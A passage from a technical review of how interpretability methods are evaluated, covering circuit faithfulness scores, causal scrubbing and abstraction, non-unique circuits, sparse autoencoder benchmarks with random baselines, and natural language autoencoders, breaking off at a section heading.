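These choices strongly affect the score. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the circuit from *Interpretability in the Wild* with several reasonable variants of the original method. Some gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating the connections between components, called edges, gave higher scores than ablating whole components. The variant that best matched the circuit's definition, which ablated edges at specific positions in the text, had a median score well over 100%.

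The average also hid large differences between prompts. A circuit that scores 200% on one prompt and 0% on another averages 100% but matches the model on neither. Miller and colleagues found a few prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. They recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

A test can also overrate a circuit by keeping more of the model than the circuit includes. For example, when a circuit includes only one of a head's connections to later components, some tests keep all of them. Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the connections in the circuit.

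Even when the program a model runs is known, the correct circuit depends on the kind of ablation. Tracr is a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. Miller and colleagues examined a Tracr model that computes what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. The connection belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but not under resampling, which puts the same information back. Earlier researchers had tested three automated search methods that used resampling, but compared their results with a circuit based on zero ablation, so the methods seemed to make mistakes. All three recovered the circuit perfectly when it was based on resampling too.

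Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation is part of the task's definition. For the names task, replacing activations with zeros makes sense if the circuit should include whatever makes the model predict a name, while using means makes sense if that part is assumed. This seems right, so a specification should state the replacement in advance. *Position* (2026) lists further assumptions that researchers should disclose when they patch activations: that the circuit covers all the causal pathways, that patching does not activate a normally dormant pathway, and that the output measure captures the property of interest.

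### Causal scrubbing

Faithfulness tests which components matter but not what they do. A circuit diagram with the wrong label on every head gets the same score as one with the right labels. Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests the labels too.

The researcher draws the hypothesis as a small diagram of the calculation and says which part of the model does each step. In one of Redwood Research's examples, a model receives three numbers. According to the hypothesis, activation A represents whether the first number is greater than 3, activation B represents whether the second is, and activation D represents whether at least one of them is. The hypothesis also says that activation C and the third number don't matter.

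The hypothesis implies that certain swaps are harmless. The first number is greater than 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so the value of A from one run should work equally well in the other. If the model's output depends on whether the first number is 5 or 8, the swap will cause errors. The hypothesis allows C to take its value from any input. The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards, picking a random replacement at each step from those the hypothesis allows. The researcher then compares the model's average performance with and without the swaps.

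Redwood Research applied this to a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The hypothesis was that two heads check whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of both kinds, while a third head checks that no parenthesis closes before it has opened. If so, the third head's output should be interchangeable between any two strings that pass its check.

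A vague hypothesis can pass easily because it allows few swaps. For example, the claim that the model as a whole computes the right answer allows almost none. Redwood Research suggests starting with a broad hypothesis and making it more specific while checking the score. The method also tests only which inputs a component treats alike. The labels "greater than 3" and "3 or less" divide the inputs in the same way, so a hypothesis would get the same result with either label. Redwood Research acknowledges that the test cannot rule out every incorrect hypothesis. The comparison also uses average performance, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

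### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction also compares a network with a simpler algorithm, but its experiments typically aim to change the network's answer. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it first adds the first two and stores the result in a group of neurons. The researcher runs the network on 4 + 5 + 6 and saves the activations of those neurons, which should represent 9. The researcher then inserts these activations into the same neurons while the network processes 1 + 2 + 3. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now answer 12 (9 + 3) instead of 6.

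This is called an interchange intervention, and the email developers' plan to switch the answer from Anna to Tom is another example. The score is the share of interventions after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. This test is harder to pass by accident than one in which nothing should change, because the network must produce a specific new answer. The variable may be spread across many neurons, and researchers can use an optimisation method to search for the combination that represents it.

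The method only tests algorithms that someone has thought of. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* notes that researchers who test the wrong hypotheses may miss a real causal structure. The formal definition is also all-or-nothing, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this makes it hard to reason about explanations that are partly right. For example, an experiment may give a score of 0.9, but the definition gives no meaning to an algorithm being 90% correct.

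A deeper problem is how to translate between activations and the algorithm's variables. In the addition example, a researcher needs a rule for reading 9 off a group of neurons. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that if this rule can be arbitrarily complicated, causal abstraction becomes vacuous, because the researcher can then align the network with algorithms that don't describe how it works. Allowing only simple rules, such as weighted sums of activations, avoids this but misses any information the network stores in a more complicated form. A high score therefore means little unless the researcher states which rules they allowed.

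### When a worse circuit gets a higher score

Researchers also use faithfulness to choose between circuits, which works only if better circuits get higher scores. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) reported that they often don't.

They compared pairs of circuits of equal size, so that neither had an advantage from containing more of the model. Each circuit received a faithfulness score, F, for how closely its next-word probabilities matched the full model's on one set of prompts. (F is the negative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, so higher is better.) Each also received a score, Q, for how often its answer matched the full model's on a separate set of prompts. They call a pair misranked if one circuit has a higher Q but the other has a higher F.

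The study covered 14 tasks. Four came from language models with published circuits: the names task, completing Python documentation, predicting acronyms, and "Greater-Than", in which the model must complete a year so that it comes after an earlier one. For Greater-Than, Q measures whether the answer is a later year. The other ten tasks came from InterpBench, a collection of semi-synthetic transformers with specified circuits. One InterpBench circuit has 30 listed connections, but Geng and colleagues had to keep 587 to reproduce what it computes, because its components pass on their outputs through unlisted connections.

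One experiment altered the known circuits by swapping some components for others, without a search method. With resampling as the replacement, F misranked between 4.4% and 7.8% of pairs of altered circuits on the four language-model tasks, and between 0.7% and 16.3% on the InterpBench tasks. Some altered circuits scored higher than the known circuit but reproduced the model's behaviour less well.

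Geng and colleagues then compared circuits found by four automated search methods. ACDC tests connections by removing them one at a time, and keeps those that affect the output. EAP and EAP-IG estimate each connection's effect from gradients, and Edge-SP learns which connections to keep. The table gives their results for the four language-model tasks.

| Search method | Pairs misranked, resampling | Pairs misranked, means | Pairs misranked, zeros | Average loss in Q when misranked, resampling |
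|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 2.0 points |

Misranking rates under resampling were 13.2% to 24.4%, but the last column shows that most of the mistakes led to only small losses. Q came from 100 prompts with three replacements each, so one percentage point is three answers out of 300. Many of these pairs were nearly tied, and chance probably accounts for some of the reversals. Among the altered circuits for the language-model tasks, 333 of the 2,879 misrankings under resampling lost at least five points, but those 333 were less than 1% of all the pairs compared. Using the logit difference or the difference in probabilities for F gave similar misranking rates among the discovered circuits, so the choice of formula does not explain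 the misrankings.

Changing the replacement had a much larger effect. For altered Greater-Than circuits, using zeros instead of resampling raised the misranking rate from 4.4% to 53.4%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The circuits that F wrongly favoured lost an average of 25.5 points.

Geng and colleagues attribute these misrankings to what they call context distortion. The components inside a circuit still receive inputs from outside it, and replacing those inputs changes what the components compute. A circuit may then score well because it works well with the replacement inputs. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs of circuits whose Q differed by at least half a point and restored some of the original signals from the full model, leaving the circuits unchanged. In 96 of the 100 cases, restoring a particular set of signals reversed the ranking, both on the prompts used to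 find that set and on new ones. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough.

This shows that rankings can depend on a few signals from outside the circuit. It is weaker evidence that distortion caused the original mistakes, because the search tried up to 50 sets of signals per pair. Knowing how often the same search reverses correct rankings would help in judging this evidence. Geng and colleagues also point out that a restored signal may supply information the circuit could not compute, so restoration is a diagnostic and does not give a better faithfulness score.

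The main limitation is that Q itself uses resampling. The "better" circuit in each pair is the one that gives better answers when activations from other prompts replace those in the rest of the model. The Greater-Than result therefore shows that circuit rankings differ greatly between zeros and resampling, but not that resampling is right. If Geng and colleagues had defined Q with zeros, resampling might have looked like the faulty method.

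When F and Q both use resampling, this objection disappears, but it is less clear why the two scores disagree. The distortion is the same in both, so it can't by itself explain the difference. Part of the difference must come from using different prompts, or from comparing whole distributions in one score and single answers in the other. A circuit's Q score also doesn't show whether the circuit is the mechanism the model uses. The published circuit for Python documentation agreed with its own model on only 34% of the held-out prompts, and the score doesn't show whether the circuit is poor or resampling disrupts it.

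### Several circuits for one behaviour

When circuits tie for first place, even a score that ranks every pair correctly gives no basis for choosing between them. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* concludes that explanations of neural networks are not identifiable in this sense under current criteria.

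The experiment used a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough to test every possible circuit, and 85 circuits gave perfect answers with everything else removed. XOR can also be computed through different intermediate steps, for example as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". On average, there were 536 ways to assign logical steps to a perfect circuit's neurons that were consistent with their activations.

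Causal abstraction did not solve the problem. The researchers took two algorithms for XOR and searched the network for places where either algorithm passed every interchange intervention. They found 159, including some for each algorithm. Increasing the neurons per hidden layer from two to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

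These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement. A perfect circuit did not have to be minimal, so two circuits that differ by one useless connection count separately. XOR also has only four combinations of inputs, which gives a wrong explanation few chances to fail. Training a network to compute several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions. Language models do far more than four things, but they are also far larger. The paper responds to the objection that these are toy networks by arguing that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should show why.

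Tests on real language models provide some evidence that separate groups of neurons can each be enough to change an answer. Yavuz asked three small models questions such as "Who is the enemy of the main character of The Lion King?", which requires the model to identify Simba before answering "Scar". Replacing the activations of 12 neurons with their activations on the simpler question about the main character usually made the model prefer "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where replacing all 12 changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone.

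This result is a useful warning against treating a group of neurons as indispensable, but it is not clear evidence of rival mechanisms. Because the neurons' effects mostly added up, 12 neurons that together push the model well past the point where its answer changes could easily include two separate groups of four that each push it far enough. Separate groups were also more common when the model had only a slight preference for the correct answer, which fits this explanation, although Yavuz describes that pattern as exploratory.

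Uniqueness matters to the email developers, who want to edit one component and need to know whether another circuit will keep producing the wrong name. People who ask only that an explanation predict or control the model can argue that uniqueness doesn't matter. They can point to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

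Choosing the simplest explanation helps only sometimes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example of two minimal explanations that simplicity cannot decide between, because the model has a symmetry that swaps them. Stricter criteria seem more promising. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* suggests requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to give a causal reason for leaving out any component. Nobody has shown that this would leave only one explanation, and for some networks it may not.

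For circuits, the most persuasive reply is that different circuits can be samples of the same mechanism. Makou and colleagues studied a copying task in which a model reads a sequence such as A B C D, followed later by A B C, and must predict D. They ran ACDC on five models of different sizes, using common words in some runs and rare words in others, and obtained 75 circuits. The circuits for common and rare words looked different, but connections that appeared only in the rare-word circuits also helped with common words, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

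A finding of no difference is convincing only if the test could have detected one. So Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to follow two rules that relied on different components, and their method detected the difference. They did not look for specialisation at particular positions in the text or among features within a component, so the circuits could still differ in those ways.

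Some differences between circuits result from a poor search. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a search on ordinary two-person sentences for the names task produced a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.07 on those sentences. A search on sentences with added filler produced a circuit that scored 0.33 on the same ordinary sentences. Because the second circuit was more faithful even on the sentences used to find the first, the difference between them isn't evidence that the model uses separate mechanisms for the two kinds of sentence.

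Makou and colleagues recommend running the search several times, keeping the connections that most runs select, and testing each circuit on the inputs used to find the others. The email developers could then identify which parts of their circuit are accidents of a single search, but they still would not know what the remaining parts compute. The XOR networks show that two incompatible accounts of what a circuit's parts compute can both pass every interchange intervention.

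## Testing feature labels, and testing the scores themselves

The email developers can show that a component matters without knowing what it represents. Researchers often try to work out what it represents using the labelled features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE may have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to read through, so language models write and grade the labels. The grades need testing too, since a bad label might get a good grade.

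### How a feature gets a label and a score

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns a list of activations, x, into a much longer list of feature values, h, most of which are zero. The decoder holds one direction for each feature and adds up the directions of the active features to produce x̂, an approximation of x. In the basic version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of the feature values, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

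Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, followed the usual procedure for labelling features and scoring the labels. For each feature, they gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 of the texts that activated the feature most strongly and asked for a short description, such as "math expressions". A separate GPT-4o-mini judge then received the description and 100 test texts, 50 that activated the feature and 50 random ones that did not. The judge predicted which texts activated the feature, and the score is the share of texts it classified correctly. A judge that was right about 45 of the activating texts and 42 of the others would score 0.87, while guessing gives 0.5.

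Random texts make this an easy test. Suppose the email developers find a feature that fires only on a name that has already appeared in the text, and a language model labels it "people's names". If few of the random texts contain names, the judge will get most answers right even though the label is much too broad. A harder test would include texts in which every name appears only once.

Separate scores can help show what is wrong with a label. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) uses three. Clarity measures whether new texts, written by a language model to fit the label, activate the feature more than control texts do. Responsiveness measures whether existing texts that fit the label activate the feature. Purity measures how well the label separates texts that activate the feature strongly from those that activate it weakly. The label "people's names" should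 do badly on responsiveness, because most texts with names would not activate the feature.

### What SAEBench measures

A label score concerns one feature, but people who design SAEs want to know whether a whole dictionary is good. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, combined eight metrics into a suite that has become the standard:

- Loss recovered: replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and see how well the model still predicts text.
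- Automated interpretability: average the label score over a sample of features.
- Sparse probing: try to detect a concept, such as the language of a text, from only a few features.
- Feature absorption: look for features with arbitrary gaps, such as one that fires on most words starting with S but misses some because other features have taken them over.
- RAVEL: edit features to change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, and check that related facts stay the same.
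- Unlearning: suppress features to remove knowledge of one subject without harming others.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR): train a classifier on data in which, for example, every doctor is male, remove the features most associated with gender, and measure how much of the bias disappears.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP): remove the features that matter most for recognising one profession, and check that recognition of other professions suffers less.

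Loss recovered has the same form as the faithfulness score for circuits, but it uses the SAE's reconstruction instead of the circuit, prediction error instead of the logit difference, and zeros as the replacement activations.

Karvonen and colleagues applied the suite to more than 200 SAEs. Designs that reconstructed activations better for a given number of active features were not reliably better at the other tasks. Matryoshka SAEs, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, did slightly worse on reconstruction but came first on five metrics: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. This is a good reason to prefer them only if the metrics are sound. *AbsTopK* (2025), which proposes another SAE design, leaves out the suite's label score because others had questioned its reliability.

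### Random controls

One way to test a score is to apply it to something that should fail. This idea became well known in interpretability through work on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a model's answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, either all at once or layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. The maps should change. For a model that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, for example, a gradient-based explanation is just (w₁, w₂), so new weights give a new explanation. A second test compared the trained model's maps with those of a model trained on shuffled labels. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, did not depend on the model's weights or its training data.

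*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) made this verdict less clear by showing that a method can fail a random control because of the test data. If an image contains a single object, a random network's map may highlight it because there is nothing else to highlight. The study instead used images that contained both a digit and a shape, and trained one model to recognise the digit and another to recognise the shape. Guided backpropagation now passed, highlighting the object each model was meant to use.

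In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the test to SAEs. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. They then trained SAEs on the original and randomised models and had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 features from each. A judge had to decide whether the marked words in a text were the ones that activated the feature. The scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped in the largest model, but the randomised versions scored lower in small models.

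In another control, a word got new random numbers every time it occurred, and the label scores fell to about chance. This suggests that the randomised models did well because a random network still treats the same word consistently. An SAE can therefore find a feature that fires only on "river", and "the word river" is then a correct label. Heap and colleagues also found a difference that the label score does not measure, in how widely each feature's activation was spread over different words. In trained models, the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if the features became more abstract, while in randomised models the features stayed tied to one or a few words.

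Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and randomised part of the SAE instead. In one baseline, they froze the decoder's directions at random values with the same covariance as the real activations. In a second, they trained the decoder but kept each direction's cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or above (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). In a third, they froze the encoder, so what each feature responds to was set at random and training could adjust only the thresholds and the decoder. Their main result was that these baselines matched fully trained SAEs, with scores of 0.87 against 0.90 for labels, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for RAVEL editing.

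These figures use the best baseline for each task, and no baseline did well on every task. The table gives results for one SAE design on the small model Gemma-2-2B. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

| Version of the SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one feature | RAVEL editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
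| Decoder frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Across two language models and several kinds of baseline, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The baseline that matched it on editing was clearly worse at probing, and the one that nearly matched it on probing was much worse at editing. Label scores also varied between baselines, with only about 30% of features scoring above 0.7 when the encoder was frozen.

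The second baseline is also only partly random. Its encoder trains freely, and a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a learned part of length 0.6 (since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1), which allows a similarity of about 0.6 with a real feature. But when Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity from 0.8 to 0.95, which cuts the learned part to about 0.3, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. This suggests that learning in the decoder doesn't explain most of the baseline's success.

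In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested an SAE with random weights, adjusted only so that the usual number of features fired. It scored 0.69 for labels, against 0.79 for the trained SAE, and did much worse at editing, with 0.29 against 0.70. Both scores are lower for a random SAE, but 0.69 is high for a dictionary that has learned nothing. Anyone who reports the 0.79 should also report the 0.69.

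Chanin also shuffled a trained SAE's decoder, so that each feature kept its firing pattern but got another feature's direction. The label score stayed at 0.79 and the probing scores barely changed, because these metrics use only the encoder. The editing score fell to 0.29. A label can therefore accurately describe when a feature fires even if the feature's direction is wrong.

When a random baseline matches a score, the score alone is not evidence for anything the baseline lacks. The randomised Pythia models lack training, so a high label score cannot show that a feature reflects something the model learned. A match does not prove that trained SAEs find nothing more than random ones, and both Heap and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues reject that conclusion. Individual labels can also still be correct, as when a feature labelled "river" does fire on "river".

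### Repeated runs

Most of the remaining checks come from Chanin, who also worked on SAEBench. The audit covered sparse probing, SCR, TPP, the label score, RAVEL, and a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five.

The first step was to run each metric five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed, which determines things like which features the label test samples. Any difference between the runs is noise. If s is the standard deviation of the scores, then two SAEs with one run each must differ by more than

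2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

before the difference is significant at the usual 5% level. The factor √2 is there because both scores are noisy. The factor 2.78 would be 1.96 if the true standard deviation were known, but an estimate from five runs is itself uncertain. The label score had a standard deviation of 0.004, and 3.93 × 0.004 is about 0.016. If one SAE scores 0.84 and another 0.85, a single run of each can't show which is better.

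| Metric | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, 113 datasets, five features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Label score | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Probing, five datasets, one feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, changing the intended fact | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| SCR, 10 features removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
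| SCR, 500 features removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 features removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

TPP is especially noisy. At its standard setting, which removes 10 features, the mean score was 0.025 and the standard deviation was 0.010, so the smallest reliable difference is larger than the mean score. The overall RAVEL score is very stable because it averages two parts that vary in opposite directions: success at changing the intended fact and success at leaving other facts alone. Each part varies by almost 0.02 between runs, but when one goes up, the other goes down.

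Averaging several runs lowers the threshold. With three runs per SAE, Chanin's formula gives about 2.3s, or 0.009 for labels. (Chanin puts it at roughly 1.6s, which does not follow from the formula.) The threshold also depends on the SAE and the size of the test. The label score in the table used 1,000 features, but when Chanin sampled only 200, the standard deviation on another SAE was 0.010, which implies a threshold of at least 0.039. Korznikov and colleagues also sampled 200 features, and ran the label test once. Their gap between 0.87 and 0.90 is therefore probably within the noise, and we can't conclude from it that the trained SAE is better or that the two are equal.

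### Dictionaries with known features

A score can give the same result every time and still measure the wrong thing. To check whether a score measures SAE quality, researchers need SAEs whose quality they already know, and they can get these by using artificial activations. They choose a set of feature directions, generate activations by adding up a few of them at a time, train an SAE on these activations, and check whether it finds the original directions.

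Korznikov and colleagues generated activations of length 100 from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at once. When all features were equally common, three of four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance, but one of the three, BatchTopK, found only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9% of the features. They then made some features much rarer than others, as in real models. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the features and the others found only 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features. TopK's success did not carry over to real activations, where partly random versions of it remained competitive with the trained version.

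Chanin tested the metrics with SynthSAEBench-16k, an artificial dataset with 16,384 features. Many of the features are arranged in families, so that a specific feature can fire only if a more general one does. Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs on the dataset, each with room for 4,096 features, and ranked them by how closely their directions matched those of the true features. Chanin then checked whether SAEBench's metrics ranked the SAEs in a similar order. A rank correlation of +1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

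Sparse probing did reasonably well, with correlations between +0.48 and +0.87 for tasks that involved features the SAEs had room for. With 16 features, however, the simplest tasks became too easy, and nearly every SAE scored over 99% on them although their true quality varied a lot. TPP at its standard setting had a correlation of −0.03, so its ranking was useless. With 10 features removed, SCR had a correlation of +0.65, but with 500 removed the correlation was −0.64, meaning that better SAEs tended to get worse scores. Even with 10 removed, SCR ranked a perfect SAE, built directly from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

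SCR's result also depended on details of the artificial data. When Chanin changed how often and how strongly features fired, the correlation at the standard setting ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. Each variant had only five trained SAEs, so the exact values mean little, but a usable score should not be this sensitive to such changes.

Neither the label score nor RAVEL could be tested this way, because artificial features have no words for a label to describe and RAVEL needs a real language model to edit. The evidence that label scores track the quality of a dictionary is therefore weaker than the evidence that probing scores do, even though label scores are more repeatable than some probing scores.

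### Scores that fall during training

An SAE should improve as it trains, so its scores should rise. Chanin trained four SAEs of two designs on 1.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and ran the metrics at 28 points during training. SCR fell as training went on when 500 features were removed, and TPP fell for all four SAEs when 50 or more were. SCR fell for two of the four even at its standard setting of 10 removed features, so someone who relied on it could conclude that they should have stopped training early.

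This check is not conclusive, because a score that falls during training might still be correct. Training rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and the pressure for sparsity causes feature absorption, so some useful properties could get worse while reconstruction improves. This is a weak defence of SCR and TPP, because they also did badly on artificial data, where the right answer was known. The other metrics mostly rose during training, but so does reconstruction quality, which can be high even when most of the features are wrong.

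Chanin also checked whether the metrics could tell similar SAEs apart, as designers usually need to. He trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in a single setting, each three times from different random starting points. For each of 34 scores, he calculated how much of the variation came from the setting and how much from the random start or from fluctuations during training. The setting accounted for more than 20% of the variation in only seven scores, a level that pure noise would reach less than once in a thousand tries. These were four basic measures such as reconstruction error, the larger probing test with one and with five features, and the overall RAVEL score. The setting accounted for 16% of the variation in the label score, which Chanin counts as weak evidence of a difference. In the original probing test with one feature, the setting accounted for 5% and the random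 start for 71%.

The last figure shows that the thresholds in the noise table are too low for judging a design. They cover only the variation between repeated tests of one SAE, and retraining the same SAE changes the score further. The poor result of the other 27 scores may not mean they are bad scores. Reconstruction error ranked the four versions in the same order every time, so the setting had some effect, but it may have barely changed how interpretable the features were, in which case a good score should not separate the versions.

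Chanin advises against using SCR and TPP, but would still report reconstruction, both versions of sparse probing, the overall RAVEL score and the label score. The larger probing test did best overall. The case for Matryoshka SAEs is weaker without SCR and TPP, but they also led on absorption, RAVEL and probing. Most of the audit used a single language model, and the artificial data may differ from real activations in ways that matter.

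### Comparing features with human annotations

Researchers can connect features with concepts by having a language model label the features, or by starting from concepts that people have already annotated. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) took the second approach with SAEs trained on image models, in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They used photographs of birds with annotations such as "spotted breast", and of everyday scenes with lists of the objects in them.

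For each concept, they searched for up to three features that together fired on the images with the concept and not on the others. Such a match could be a coincidence, for example if the features detect leaves and spotted birds mostly appear against leaves. So they used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differed in one respect, such as the same bird with a plain and a spotted breast. From the plain picture to the spotted one, the features matched to "spotted" should switch on and those matched to "plain" should switch off. Their score, TAPAScore, is the average change in the first group minus the average change in the second, so a perfect result is 1 − (−1) = 2.

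The score was close to zero for an untrained SAE and for random activations, and clearly better for trained SAEs. The quality of the original matches also separated trained from untrained SAEs. Three older scores were less reliable. One hardly changed across the three conditions, another failed on the birds but not on the everyday scenes, and the third was better for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

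The edited pictures also exposed a problem with large dictionaries. For TopK SAEs on the bird photographs, matches improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 features, but TAPAScore peaked early and then dropped sharply. A larger dictionary has more features that might match a concept by chance. TAPAScore is therefore a useful addition to matching, but it gives no credit to features for concepts that nobody has annotated. Klotz and colleagues also used completely untrained SAEs as their control. The partly random SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues would be a harder test.

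### When a feature fires and what it does

The email developers want a feature they can edit, but most of these scores only concern when a feature fires. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) ranked features by how much their activations varied with the model's answers across many prompts. In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed that probability, while ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403. They chose this example after seeing the results, but the same problem appeared across four combinations of model and SAE.

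Ordinary text produces only certain combinations of activations, and an edit can push the model outside them. Two models could respond identically to every prompt in a dataset and still react in opposite ways to the same edit. No statistic based only on activations and outputs for those prompts can rule this out.

Researchers who have the weights can make better predictions with the gradient, which describes how the output responds to a small change in each activation. For an edit Δ to the activations H and an output F, the estimated effect is the average of Δ · ∇F(H) over the prompts. Among ablations that had any effect, this estimate correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91% to 97% of cases. A linear prediction based on how the feature and the output varied together was right in only 17% to 35% of cases. This is worse than guessing "rise" or "fall" at random, probably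 in part because the linear method looked only at the last position in the prompt and so predicted no change for features that fired earlier.

The gradient is exact only for very small edits, so the email developers should use it to choose candidate features and then ablate those features to confirm their effect. A feature labelled "repeated names" might fire on exactly the right words and still have little influence on which name the assistant writes.

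## Testing text explanations by rebuilding the activation

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a whole activation, at one position in one text, in a few short paragraphs, whereas a feature label covers only one feature. The email developers could apply an NLA at the end of "Tom gave the keys to" and read its description of the names, but they would have no correct description to compare it with. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, gives the lack of a correct description as the reason a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the text.

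### How an NLA learns to write explanations

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt to describe an activation, with the activation inserted in place of one word. The reconstructor stops at the layer the activation came from. It receives only the verbalizer's text and outputs a list of numbers as an estimate of the original activation.

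An unmodified copy of the model writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a word, because it has never processed one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut off ordinary texts at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 which features of each text a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. Claude is given only the text, so its summaries are guesses about what the activation contains.

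Reinforcement learning follows the warm start. In the NLAs for open models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from each. Training makes the verbalizer more likely to write explanations like those that led to smaller errors. The reconstructor trains on the same explanations at the same time. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from writing very differently from how it wrote after the warm start.

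The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²).

Here h is an activation, ĥ is its reconstruction, and h̄ is the average of the activations. Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and each has a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the NLA reconstructs the first exactly but reconstructs the second as (0.6, 0.8), the squared errors are 0 and 0.4, which average 0.2. FVE is then 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6. An NLA that always output the average would score 0, and one that reconstructed every activation exactly would score 1.

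The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 GPUs. FVE is a poor way to compare NLAs for different models. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE of Anthropic's three Claude NLAs, but it did best on four of five tests of whether the text revealed facts that the activation should contain.

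### What the score leaves out

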